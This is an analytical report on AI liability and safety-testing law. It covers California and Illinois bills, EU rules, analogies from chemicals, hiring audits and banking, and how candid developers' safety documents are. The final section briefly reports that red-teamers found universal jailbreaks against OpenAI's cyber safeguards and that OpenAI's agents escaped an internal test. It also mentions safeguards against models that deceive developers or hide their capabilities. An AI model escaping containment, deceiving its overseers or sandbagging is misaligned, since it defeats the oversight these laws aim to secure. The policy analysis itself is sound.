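If the laboratory complied with SB 53 by asking only the forty multiple-choice questions that its framework promised, the bereaved families could still argue that a careful developer would have run a trial with volunteers after two of the laboratory's own biologists raised the alarm. Showing that its rivals tested no more thoroughly wouldn't necessarily clear the laboratory. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few operators supplied radios at the time.

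Good records can still greatly help a careful developer defend itself. After a disaster, a jury may find it hard to believe that the danger ever looked small. A dated file with the test's design, the scores and the reasons for the release shows what evidence the company had when it made the decision. If the scores were bad and the company's response was weak, the same file helps the victims' families make their case against it.

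SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, sets up a voluntary system in which the state designates expert auditors of AI. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit performed to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) says an audit can help companies mitigate their liability.

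That is true of a favourable audit, but the clause applies whether or not the developer did well, so the families could presumably use a bad audit against the company. A good audit may not prove much. The act defines a covered audit as one that examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an auditor could confirm that the laboratory had followed its framework without asking whether forty questions could reveal the danger. Even without the clause, a court would probably have let the jury hear about a competent audit.

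According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI supported California's SB 813 and a companion act that creates a register of auditors, and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both acts because California would be creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The state then has until 2028 to write the criteria for auditors, although Newsom has ordered officials to move some deadlines forward.

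### A presumption of reasonable care

An earlier version of SB 813, as amended in April 2025, would have given developers more protection. Courts would have presumed that a developer took due care if a certifying body had approved its model and the approval was in force when the injury happened. The injured person could have overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it.

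That standard isn't hard to meet for a family with a good expert witness. The presumption would have mattered more to a family that couldn't get the company's internal assessments, which might have had no evidence to present. Among certified developers, one that kept few records could therefore have fared better than one that kept thorough records. Legislators later deleted the presumption, according to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). By January 2026, after the deletion, the trade association TechNet was complaining that the bill "lacks clear incentives", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

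Colorado's 2024 AI act, which the state has since replaced, also used a presumption. It required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and presumed they had done so if they met the act's documentation and other duties. The presumption applied only when the attorney general enforced the act, since private individuals couldn't sue under it.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, presumes that every defendant used reasonable care, even one with no documentation. It also gives a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through testing, including adversarial testing, or through an internal review if the company substantially follows a recognised framework for managing AI risk. It is unusual for a law to reward a company for looking for its own violations. But the defence applies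 only to the state attorney general's claims under the act, which mostly bans building or using AI with a harmful purpose, such as inciting people to hurt themselves. A developer that never intended its model to help with weapons probably hasn't broken the act, and the defence wouldn't protect it from a negligence suit.

### A complete defence

As introduced, SB 813 would have defeated any claim for injury or property damage, except one for intentional misconduct, if a private certifier had approved the model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, gives the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the pedestrian's family could recover nothing under the bill from the company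 or the software's developer.

Another objection in the analysis was that the defence would reward ignorance. Only intentional misconduct would defeat it, so companies using a certified model would be "incentivized not to examine the potential dangers", so that nobody could show they had caused harm on purpose. A developer would have little financial reason to keep looking for problems once it had its certificate. Certifiers competing for business might also lower their standards.

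The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers. It later described the scheme as a mixture of "legal risk mitigation, regulatory innovation, and business incentive alignment", and cited accounting standards as a successful example of rules that an industry body writes with state backing. A group of academics and other experts supported the original bill because they thought independent specialists could update safety standards faster than a government agency.

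Several business groups opposed it despite the protection it offered. The California Chamber of Commerce thought its criteria were vague and disliked the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, argued that a company could already point to a certifier's strong standards in court as evidence of care, and that victims shouldn't lose their claims if the standards were weak.

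The "relevant, not conclusive" clause resulted from this dispute. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (July 2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists it among several changes the bill's author accepted in response to comments from interested groups.

SB 3444 would have protected frontier developers more directly. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had:

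- not caused them intentionally or recklessly
- published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model
- published a transparency report when it released the model

The bill defines a critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from certain conduct by an AI acting without meaningful human intervention. A careless developer could therefore have to compensate the victims if an attack seriously injured 60 people, but not if it seriously injured 600.

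The protocol has to include only a "high-level summary" of the developer's testing procedures, and the bill sets no minimum for the tests. The laboratory could qualify with its forty questions. It wouldn't need to publish a protocol or a report at all if it didn't reasonably foresee that a new model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's Code of Practice, or by making an agreement that lets a federal agency evaluate its models. The bill requires the agreement but doesn't specify what happens if the developer breaks it.

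Another clause would treat a developer as compliant if it followed a substantially similar law in another state. If California's SB 53 counts as similar, a company could gain immunity in Illinois by obeying it, even though SB 53 gives the company no immunity in California.

The bill would also have given developers more to gain from not knowing about risks. For the worst disasters, it would have removed negligence claims, against which ignorance is little help, and left only claims that the developer acted intentionally or recklessly. If nobody had written down the biologists' warning to the chief executive, the families might be unable to prove she was reckless, and the company would then keep its immunity.

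OpenAI backed the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee on 22 May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). That month, Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which requires frontier developers to publish frameworks and hire outside auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315.

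Complete defences exist elsewhere in American law, usually where a government agency has examined the product itself. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in a patient's artery during surgery. The Supreme Court held that the patient couldn't sue under state law over the design or labelling, because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the device through its full review, which took an average of 1,200 hours. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed a suit over a pacemaker that reached the market through a much quicker review. That review took about 20 hours, and the agency mainly checked whether the device was similar to an older one. SB 3444 would have given AI developers protection similar to that in *Riegel* without requiring even a short agency review.

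### Europe's rule against withholding evidence

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive takes almost the opposite approach. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and it applies through member states' national laws to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts consider compliance with safety rules, among other factors, when deciding whether a product is defective.

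A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which is important if the evidence is several million lines of test logs. If the company withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective, and the company has to prove otherwise.

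Suppose families in France sue the laboratory after an attack and submit transcripts in which the model coached the attacker. The court orders the laboratory to hand over the records of its biology trial. If it refuses, it could lose the case, whereas under SB 3444 it might have won by publishing a one-page summary. The families would still have trouble proving that the model was "defective", because it is unclear whether a model that does what a criminal asks fails to provide the safety people are entitled to expect.

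The disclosure rule has less effect on a laboratory that never ran the evaluation, because the rule covers only evidence the laboratory has. But under the directive, courts must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. If Article 55 counts as such a requirement, which no court has settled, skipping the evaluation could lead to the same presumption as hiding its results. And if the case is so technical that the claimant would face excessive difficulty proving a defect, the court can presume one once the claimant shows that it is likely.

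A company can generally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. That defence depends on what the world's experts could have found out, so choosing not to look doesn't help the company.

### What should a shield reward?

The argument for a liability shield is that it can give a developer an incentive to learn something it would otherwise prefer not to know. Whether the shield does this depends on what the developer must do to qualify.

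Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, are about to release equally capable models. Each model has a 20% chance of being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. Alder spends $2 million on a trial with volunteers, and if the result is bad, it will spend another $10 million on safeguards and delay. Birch asks its model forty multiple-choice questions at almost no cost and learns nothing useful. Both publish long safety protocols, follow them and summarise their results truthfully.

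A dangerous model has a 5% chance of leading to an attack without safeguards and a 1% chance with them. An attack costs the developer $1 billion in damages unless a liability shield applies. A bad test result on file costs Alder another $30 million on average, even after Alder adds safeguards, because the result raises the risk of punitive damages and prosecution.

| Rule | Alder's expected cost | Birch's expected cost |
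|---|---|---|
| No shield | $12 million | $10 million |
| Shield for publishing a protocol and following it | $4 million | $0 |
| Shield for running a sound test and acting on the result | $4 million | $10 million |
| Full damages, but no extra penalty for a recorded bad result | $6 million | $10 million |

Without a shield, Alder pays $2 million for the trial, plus an average of $2 million for safeguards, $2 million in damages and $6 million for having a bad result on file, for a total of $12 million. Birch pays only damages, which average $10 million. Alder is $2 million worse off even though testing properly makes an attack five times less likely. Supporters of a shield want to correct this.

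A liability shield like the one in SB 3444 makes the problem worse. It removes the damages for both companies, so Birch pays nothing and Alder has spent $4 million on tests and safeguards that the law doesn't require. Alder's managers might keep testing out of conscience, but at their shareholders' expense. The shield rewards careful testing only if Birch's forty questions don't qualify for it.

The shield must also depend on what the company does with the result. Suppose a third developer, Cedar, runs the same trial as Alder, gets a bad result and releases its model without safeguards. If a sound test were enough to earn the shield, Cedar would get it for only $2 million, half of what Alder spends, even though its model would be as dangerous as Birch's. The shield should also cover only the dangers the company tested for, so that a good biology trial doesn't protect the company from a claim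 about hacking.

Someone then has to decide whether the test was sound. If a court decides after an attack, the developer can't be sure beforehand that it is protected, and experts will argue about test design at trial, much as they would in a negligence case. If a regulator or an independent auditor decides before release, the developer gets more certainty, but a lax assessor could give Birch the same protection as Alder.

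Even a well-designed shield would leave the victims of an attack using Alder's model without compensation. The rule in the last row of the table avoids this. Alder would still pay for any harm, but the law would not punish it further for having a bad result on file if it had acted on that result. Testing properly would then cost $6 million, compared with Birch's $10 million. Cedar, which ignored its result, would pay $12 million in testing costs and damages before any punishment. With this rule, a legislature could get most of the benefit of a shield without certifying anyone's tests.

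All of this assumes that the developer can pay damages. If Birch had only $100 million, its expected damages would fall from $10 million to $1 million. A proper trial and safeguards would still cost an average of $4 million, so none of the four rules would give Birch a financial reason to test. A shield offers little to a company that has little to lose from being sued, and such a company will test only if the law requires testing and penalises failure to do it.

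## What did testing and reporting duties achieve in other fields?

In other industries, laws that required testing have usually produced more information than laws that only required companies to share what they already knew. But when nobody was likely to check, companies often did the work badly or decided that the duty didn't apply to them.

### Why American chemical makers avoided testing

A worker who develops cancer twenty years after handling a solvent can sue its manufacturer in an American court, but she needs research showing that the solvent can cause cancer. Usually only the manufacturer can afford that research, so if it never did any, she probably has no case.

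*Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) argued that chemical makers had good reason not to study whether their products were harmful. Testing whether a chemical causes cancer cost $2 million to $4 million, and customers rarely cared whether a product had been tested. A bad result could also give victims the evidence they lacked for a lawsuit. Some courts excused a company whose testing had been state of the art, but others didn't, and if the testing fell slightly short, victims could use the company's own research against it.

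Ignorance protected these companies more than it protects the laboratory's chief executive, whose ignorance helps her mainly when a prosecutor has to prove what she knew. A chemical maker's ignorance could defeat a claim even under strict liability, because nobody could prove that the product had caused the harm. Wagner criticised Shavell's finding that strict liability leads companies to gather the right amount of information, because it assumes that victims can get the evidence they need from someone else.

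AI developers may have less protection of this kind. Cancer has many possible causes and can take decades to appear, whereas investigators could find a model's answers in an attacker's transcripts within days. Slower harms, such as damage to users' mental health, would be more like the chemical cases.

### The Toxic Substances Control Act

Congress tried to get better information about chemicals through the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. As first written, the act required a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before manufacturing a new chemical and to submit any safety test results it had, but generally didn't require it to run tests. The EPA could order tests when existing data were inadequate, but only if it found that large amounts of the chemical would reach people or the environment, or already had some evidence that the chemical might present an unreasonable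 risk.

Few tests resulted. According to figures Wagner collected, only about 17% of companies' notices contained any safety information on long-term effects. By 1983 the EPA had required testing for just 4% of new chemicals, and by 1989 it had complete test data for six chemicals. A company that reported a worrying result risked an order for more tests or restrictions on sales, while one with nothing to report could usually expect the agency to leave it alone. The economic models of disclosure predict roughly this outcome.

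In 1984 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, estimated how much anyone knew about different kinds of substances. Wagner reproduces its figures, which allow a rough comparison between products that companies had to test before sale and those they didn't.

| Type of substance | Did the law generally require tests before sale? | No toxicity data | Enough data for a complete health assessment |
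|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and their inactive ingredients | Yes | 25% | 18% |
| Pesticides and their inert ingredients | Yes | 38% | 10% |
| Food additives | Yes | 46% | 5% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | No | 56% | 2% |
| Other chemicals in commerce | No | 76–82% | None |

The testing duties probably explain much of this difference, though perhaps not all of it. Drug makers, for example, also have to convince doctors that their products work. Wide use alone doesn't seem to have led to testing, since companies had tested chemicals made in large quantities no more often than those made in small ones.

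The table also suggests that a testing duty doesn't guarantee thorough testing. Even among drug ingredients, a quarter had no toxicity data, and fewer than a fifth had enough for a complete assessment.

In 2016, Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act to make it easier for the EPA to order tests. The original act mostly required companies to report what they had found. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act mostly do the same, though they also require a developer to follow its own framework.

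Wagner (2004) argued that when the stakes are high, companies avoid producing incriminating information and also pay to discredit public research on the harm. If she is right, outside research on AI models can't fully replace a testing duty.

### No data, no market

The European Union made manufacturers responsible for supplying safety information. *REACH Compliance* (Springer, Müller and colleagues, 2017) describes how the REACH regulation requires companies to register with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) any chemical they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) explains that a company may sell a chemical only after registering it and supplying the required safety information. People often summarise this rule as "no data, no market".

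REACH also specifies the information each dossier must contain, so a company can't just choose an easy test. But the company can leave out a required study if it justifies the omission, for instance by arguing that data on a similar chemical are good enough.

Many of the dossiers were deficient. By the end of 2013, ECHA had checked 1,130 of them, or 5.7% of the first batch for chemicals above 100 tonnes, and found 69% non-compliant, according to *Target met for 5% compliance checks of the 2010 registration dossiers*. That figure overstates how common non-compliance was, because the agency had used software to pick out dossiers with apparent faults. Common problems included unclear information about what the substance was and weak reasons for omitting a study. In 2018, ECHA asked for more information in 211 of 286 evaluations, according to Assent's *Report Finds Majority of REACH Registrations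 Missing Data*.

The German Environment Agency's *REACH Compliance* (2020), a broader review, reports that, on average, 45% of the data entries it evaluated complied with the rules and 24% didn't. The reviewers couldn't reach a conclusion on the other 31%. Each entry covers one kind of hazard, and failure rates varied widely by hazard. *Nearly half of REACH dossiers possibly non-compliant*, from the chemicals consultancy CIRS, gives failure rates of 46% for ecotoxicity (harm to wildlife and the environment) and 9% for reproductive toxicity.

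These are shares of entries, and a dossier contains several, so the share of dossiers with at least one failure must be higher than 24%. If a dossier had eight entries and each independently had a 24% chance of failing, 89% of dossiers would contain a failure. The true share is probably lower than 89%, because careless companies are likely to fail on several entries.

An earlier stage of the project covered 1,814 dossiers for chemicals in volumes above 1,000 tonnes a year. EVISA (2018), a chemistry information service, reported that 32% of the dossiers broke the rules, 31% complied, and the rest needed more investigation. The chemicals stayed in use, and officials planned no extra enforcement in the short term.

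A company could submit a poor dossier, start selling, and wait to see whether anyone checked it. The law required ECHA to check only 5% of dossiers, although Assent reports that the agency later planned to cover about 30% of registered substances by 2027. Checks do seem to work. CIRS's *REACH Data on Chemicals Needs to be Improved* says a large majority of companies fix their dossiers once ECHA orders them to.

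An order to fix the dossier is a weak deterrent, though. Suppose a study costs €500,000, the agency checks one dossier in twenty, and a company caught without the study only has to do it then. Leaving it out would save the company €475,000 on average.

REACH is a good guide to what may happen to high-risk systems under the EU AI Act, such as hiring software, because many companies will write files that no official may ever read. Frontier models should be easier to supervise. If only 5 to 15 providers have systemic-risk duties, the AI Office can read every Model Report instead of one in twenty. But the reports will be harder to judge, because toxicologists have standard studies for many hazards, while the Code of Practice lets a developer choose among several ways of testing for biological risk.

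### New York City's hiring audits

New York City already requires some AI testing. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to choose between job applicants to have an independent auditor check the tools every year for differences by race and sex. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that they use the tool.

The main statistic is the "impact ratio," which compares groups' selection rates. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum ratio and only requires the employer to publish the result.

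Few employers published audits or notices to applicants. In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for audits as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to other kinds of work.

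It is unclear how many of the others broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how much influence each says the software has. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law or has no duty under it, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

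Some employers seem to have audited their tools and hidden the results. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for audits of tools covered by the law and then declined to publish them. They also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the 0.8 threshold, yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits did. One employer took down an audit that had shown low ratios in two categories, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

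The penalties help explain this. An employer that skipped or hid an audit risked fines of at most $1,500 a day, or about $547,500 a year. A published audit with bad results could help federal officials or rejected applicants bring a much more expensive case, and the city gave employers no protection against such cases. An employer's lawyers might reasonably have concluded that breaking the city's law was safer.

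Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched until November 2024 and found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. The audits were often missing data on applicants' race or sex, which can hide a low ratio. For example, if a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.84. If it also rejected 20 women who had not stated their sex, the true ratio would be 0.7. The researchers concluded that the ratios for many of the tools could fall below 0.8 once missing data are counted.

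The New York State Comptroller also found New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective" in an audit covering July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The Comptroller criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)). City officials had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's team found at least 17 instances of possible non-compliance among the same companies (AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*).

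Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law led some employers to avoid the tools altogether, even without enforcement. This may not have made hiring fairer, since the people who replaced the software can also discriminate, and nobody has to audit them.

Frontier developers would find it harder to argue that the law doesn't apply to them, because a regulator can verify a company's computing power and revenue more easily than the weight a recruiter gives to a score. But SB 53 gives developers similar freedom over what to test, since they write their own frameworks.

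An AI developer can also give an auditor much better access than most employers in New York can. Those employers rent their tools, and usually neither they nor their auditors can see the vendor's training data or how the model works.

### When a poor assessment is itself the offence

The EU's Digital Services Act is the closest parallel to Article 55. It requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, such as the spread of illegal goods. As under the AI Act, the company carries out the assessment itself, and the European Commission can punish it for doing so badly.

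On 28 May 2026 the European Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu's 2024 assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site. Temu seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products, and it did not properly consider whether its recommendation system and paid influencers made the problem worse.

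The Commission fined Temu for its inadequate assessment, not for selling the products. Cyprus Mail's *EU fines Temu €200 million over unsafe products* (2026) reports that the Commission called the failure a particularly serious breach, even though this was Temu's first assessment under the act.

To show that the assessment was wrong, the Commission had an independent organisation buy products from the site and test them. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained chemicals above legal limits or had parts that could choke a child. The Commission also used data from customs and product-safety authorities.

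Temu's case is encouraging for those worried about perfunctory AI assessments. If the laboratory put forty multiple-choice questions to its model and reported a low biological risk, the AI Office could use its powers under the AI Act to run a proper trial and compare the results. But that would take virologists, volunteers and deep access to the model, whereas anyone can buy a charger to test. The testers in Temu's case could also measure the products against legal limits, and the AI Office would have no such limits for the model.

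Enforcement was also slow. The Commission opened its case against Temu in October 2024 and imposed the fine 19 months later. Temu then had until 28 August 2026 to propose improvements, and the authorities had about two more months to consider them. An AI developer could release and retire a model in that time.

The Commission has also rarely used its power to fine. The Temu penalty was only the second under the act and the largest so far (Slaughter and May, *European Commission fines Temu €200 million under the DSA*). Temu disagrees with the decision. The Commission is also examining how Meta and other platforms construct and justify their risk assessments (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*).

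### Banks that report too much

Fear of penalties can also make companies report too much. Banks must monitor their customers' transactions and report suspected money laundering to a government agency, which uses the reports to decide whom to investigate. A bank can be fined for failing to report a launderer, so it has reason to file when in doubt.

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models how those fines, when too high, make reports less informative. Suppose a bank has 40 highly suspicious transactions, of which 16 are money laundering, and 360 slightly odd ones, of which three are. Investigators have time for 50 cases. If the bank reports only the 40, they can check every one and catch 16 launderers. If fear of a large fine leads the bank to report all 400 without saying which are most suspicious, investigators who choose 50 at random will catch about two.

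Takáts found the evidence consistent with the model, but research in Italy suggests that stricter supervision doesn't always have this effect. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspections led banks to report more, especially when the authorities then took action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

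AI developers seem unlikely to over-report incidents under the current state laws, because there are few large developers, the penalties are small, and most kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. Over-reporting is more likely in long safety documents. A developer that fears a fine for leaving something out could put a worrying biology result on page 340, after detailed accounts of dozens of trivial risks.

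### Who set the test, who checked it and what failure cost

| Duty | Who defined the test | Who checked | What usually followed a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic Substances Control Act, as first written | The EPA, if it could justify ordering one | The EPA | Nothing, because not testing was usually legal |
| REACH | The regulation, though companies could justify omissions | ECHA, for a small share of dossiers | An order to supply the missing data |
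| Local Law 144 | The city, but employers judged whether the law covered them | An auditor hired by the employer, with weak supervision by the city | Little, despite fines of up to $1,500 a day |
| Digital Services Act | The platform, under a general legal standard | The Commission, using its own evidence | For Temu, a €200 million fine |
| Bank reporting | No fixed test, since each bank judged what was suspicious | Government agencies and inspectors | A possible fine for failing to report |

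A precise test helped less than one might expect. New York City specified the exact statistic, but most employers in the study still published nothing. The Digital Services Act required Temu only to assess its risks diligently, yet the Commission proved that it hadn't. One successful case doesn't show that most platforms do careful work, but it suggests that a regulator can enforce a general duty if it gathers its own evidence. Precise rules mainly make checking easier. ECHA could use software to find suspicious dossiers partly because it knew what each one should contain.

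An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how well independent audits work also depends a good deal on who chooses the auditor. In New York, the employer hired the auditor and could keep a bad audit private. Illinois's SB 315 likewise has developers hire their own auditors.

The right response to a failure depends on how quickly the danger appears. If a chemical causes cancer after decades of exposure, a study that arrives three years late can still prevent most of the harm. An order to run the biology trial three years after a model's release would probably come too late, especially if the developer had published the weights and could no longer withdraw the model. Frontier AI therefore needs to be checked before release, or the penalty for a missing or worthless test needs to be large enough that the developer runs a proper one without being ordered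 to.

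## How candid are the safety documents AI developers have published?

The safety documents that developers have published since SB 53 took effect in January 2026 are frank in some places and evasive in others. OpenAI has published findings that could be used against it in court, but a watchdog accuses it of omitting assessments it had promised in its framework. The evidence is a poor basis for ranking the companies because most of it concerns OpenAI, which has disclosed more than most of its rivals and attracted more scrutiny.

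### Five ways to publish less

A developer can leave much of the content out of a safety document without clearly breaking SB 53. The table shows how the laboratory could do this with its biology trial and gives the closest real case.

| Method | What the laboratory could do | Closest real case |
|---|---|---|
| Vague promise | Promise "appropriate" biological testing and decide later what that means | OpenAI's rule on safeguards for models with strong hacking skills, which it later called ambiguous |
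| Summary in place of findings | Publish one page about an eighty-page report | OpenAI's public summary of its internal report on GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards |
| Redaction | Black out the stages of the work where the model helped | No known case in a published framework or transparency report |
| Amendment | Delete the promise of a trial before the trial is due | Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause development |
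| Leaving a risk unassessed | Never promise to test for biological danger | OpenAI's missing ratings for loss of control, though its framework promised them, so the omission may be unlawful |

Redaction may prove the least useful of these methods. A developer has to explain its redactions, but it can leave information out of a summary without explanation as long as the summary isn't misleading. Redaction matters more in documents that the public never sees. CalMatters (2025) reported that the state may share incident reports with legislators and the governor, but that the versions they receive may omit information that companies call trade secrets.

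Developers can have good reasons to publish only a summary. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) summarises an internal report on the company's cyber safeguards and explains that the full version contained details useful to attackers. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group relied on the full version when it judged the safeguards sufficient, so outsiders can't check whether the evidence supported that judgment.

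The summary still contains plenty of bad news. Testers spent 3,526 hours attacking the system meant to block dangerous hacking help. They found six "universal jailbreaks", tricks that got past it on all six test requests, and 132 examples that it wrongly let through. The UK's AI Security Institute developed its own universal jailbreak in about ten hours. A company that wanted a perfunctory document would not have commissioned this work, let alone published the results.

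### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to classify dangerous capabilities and choose safeguards for them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards at that level against models that deceive their developer, sabotage safety research or hide what they can do. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. If the allegation is true, OpenAI broke its own framework about a month after California's SB 53 made such frameworks binding.

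OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework. It said a model needs these safeguards only if it combines strong hacking skills with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the documents ambiguous.

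OpenAI's defence depends on a test of long-range autonomy, but OpenAI admits in the system card that it lacks a robust one and had to use substitutes. It was also inconsistent about similar uncertainties. It assumed that the model had High hacking ability because it could not rule this out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. The first approach gives a developer a reason to test, because it must add safeguards until it can show they are unnecessary. Under the second, a developer without a good test can skip the safeguards. OpenAI's internal experts did review the substitute tests and agree that the model lacked long-range autonomy, which gives that assumption some support.

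The argument over wording also affects what SB 53 required next. If OpenAI's clarification materially changed the framework, the company had to publish and justify the change, but it had no further obligation if the clarification only explained what the framework had always meant. A developer with a vague framework can therefore settle its meaning at release, when the developer has the most to gain from a lenient interpretation.

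No official finding on the allegation has become public. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

In the same system card, OpenAI admitted that it monitored its staff's internal use of the model only after the fact, and therefore could not prevent harm well enough to meet its own standard for internal deployment. Five months later, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test, and Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether the company had properly implemented its safeguards against misaligned models.

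### Binding frameworks and voluntary ones

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The document states that it is OpenAI's frontier AI framework under California law and that OpenAI designed it to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of several AI laws. OpenAI still uses its Preparedness Framework internally and says it includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

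This division could weaken SB 53. The act penalises a large developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", so OpenAI could argue that a promise found only in the Preparedness Framework isn't enforceable under that provision. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still applies to both documents, but proving that OpenAI had misled the public would be harder than proving that it had skipped a promised test.

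Anthropic similarly published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary commitment. It then rewrote the voluntary policy around safety roadmaps and regular risk reports, effective 24 February 2026. Under the old policy, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

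There is a reasonable case for the change. If one developer stops while its rivals continue, the world may get an equally dangerous model from a less careful company. And a company that no longer intends to keep a promise is more candid if it deletes the promise than if it leaves it on its website. But outsiders lose a commitment they could have held Anthropic to, before anyone could see whether the company would honour it. Because the policy was voluntary, SB 53's duty to publish and justify amendments probably did not apply.

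Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels, according to the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites the index, which assesses nine companies twice a year.

### The missing ratings

OpenAI's legal framework is more specific than SB 53 required, and this has got the company into trouble. In it, OpenAI promises to assess every new model for four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each risk, OpenAI assigns the model a tier from one to three, which determines the precautions the company takes.

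*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published no tiers for its next three major releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI did publish evaluations under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that framework has no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI told the magazine that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53, and that the newer document explains how its existing practices align with the rules.

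OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them. That would still be hard to reconcile with SB 53, which requires a large developer to summarise the results of the assessments it makes under its framework. If OpenAI never made the assessments, it probably broke its own framework. Either way, the financial risk is small. The Midas Project alleges at least three violations, and the penalty for three would be at most $3 million. OpenAI's rivals may still respond to the allegation by promising less.

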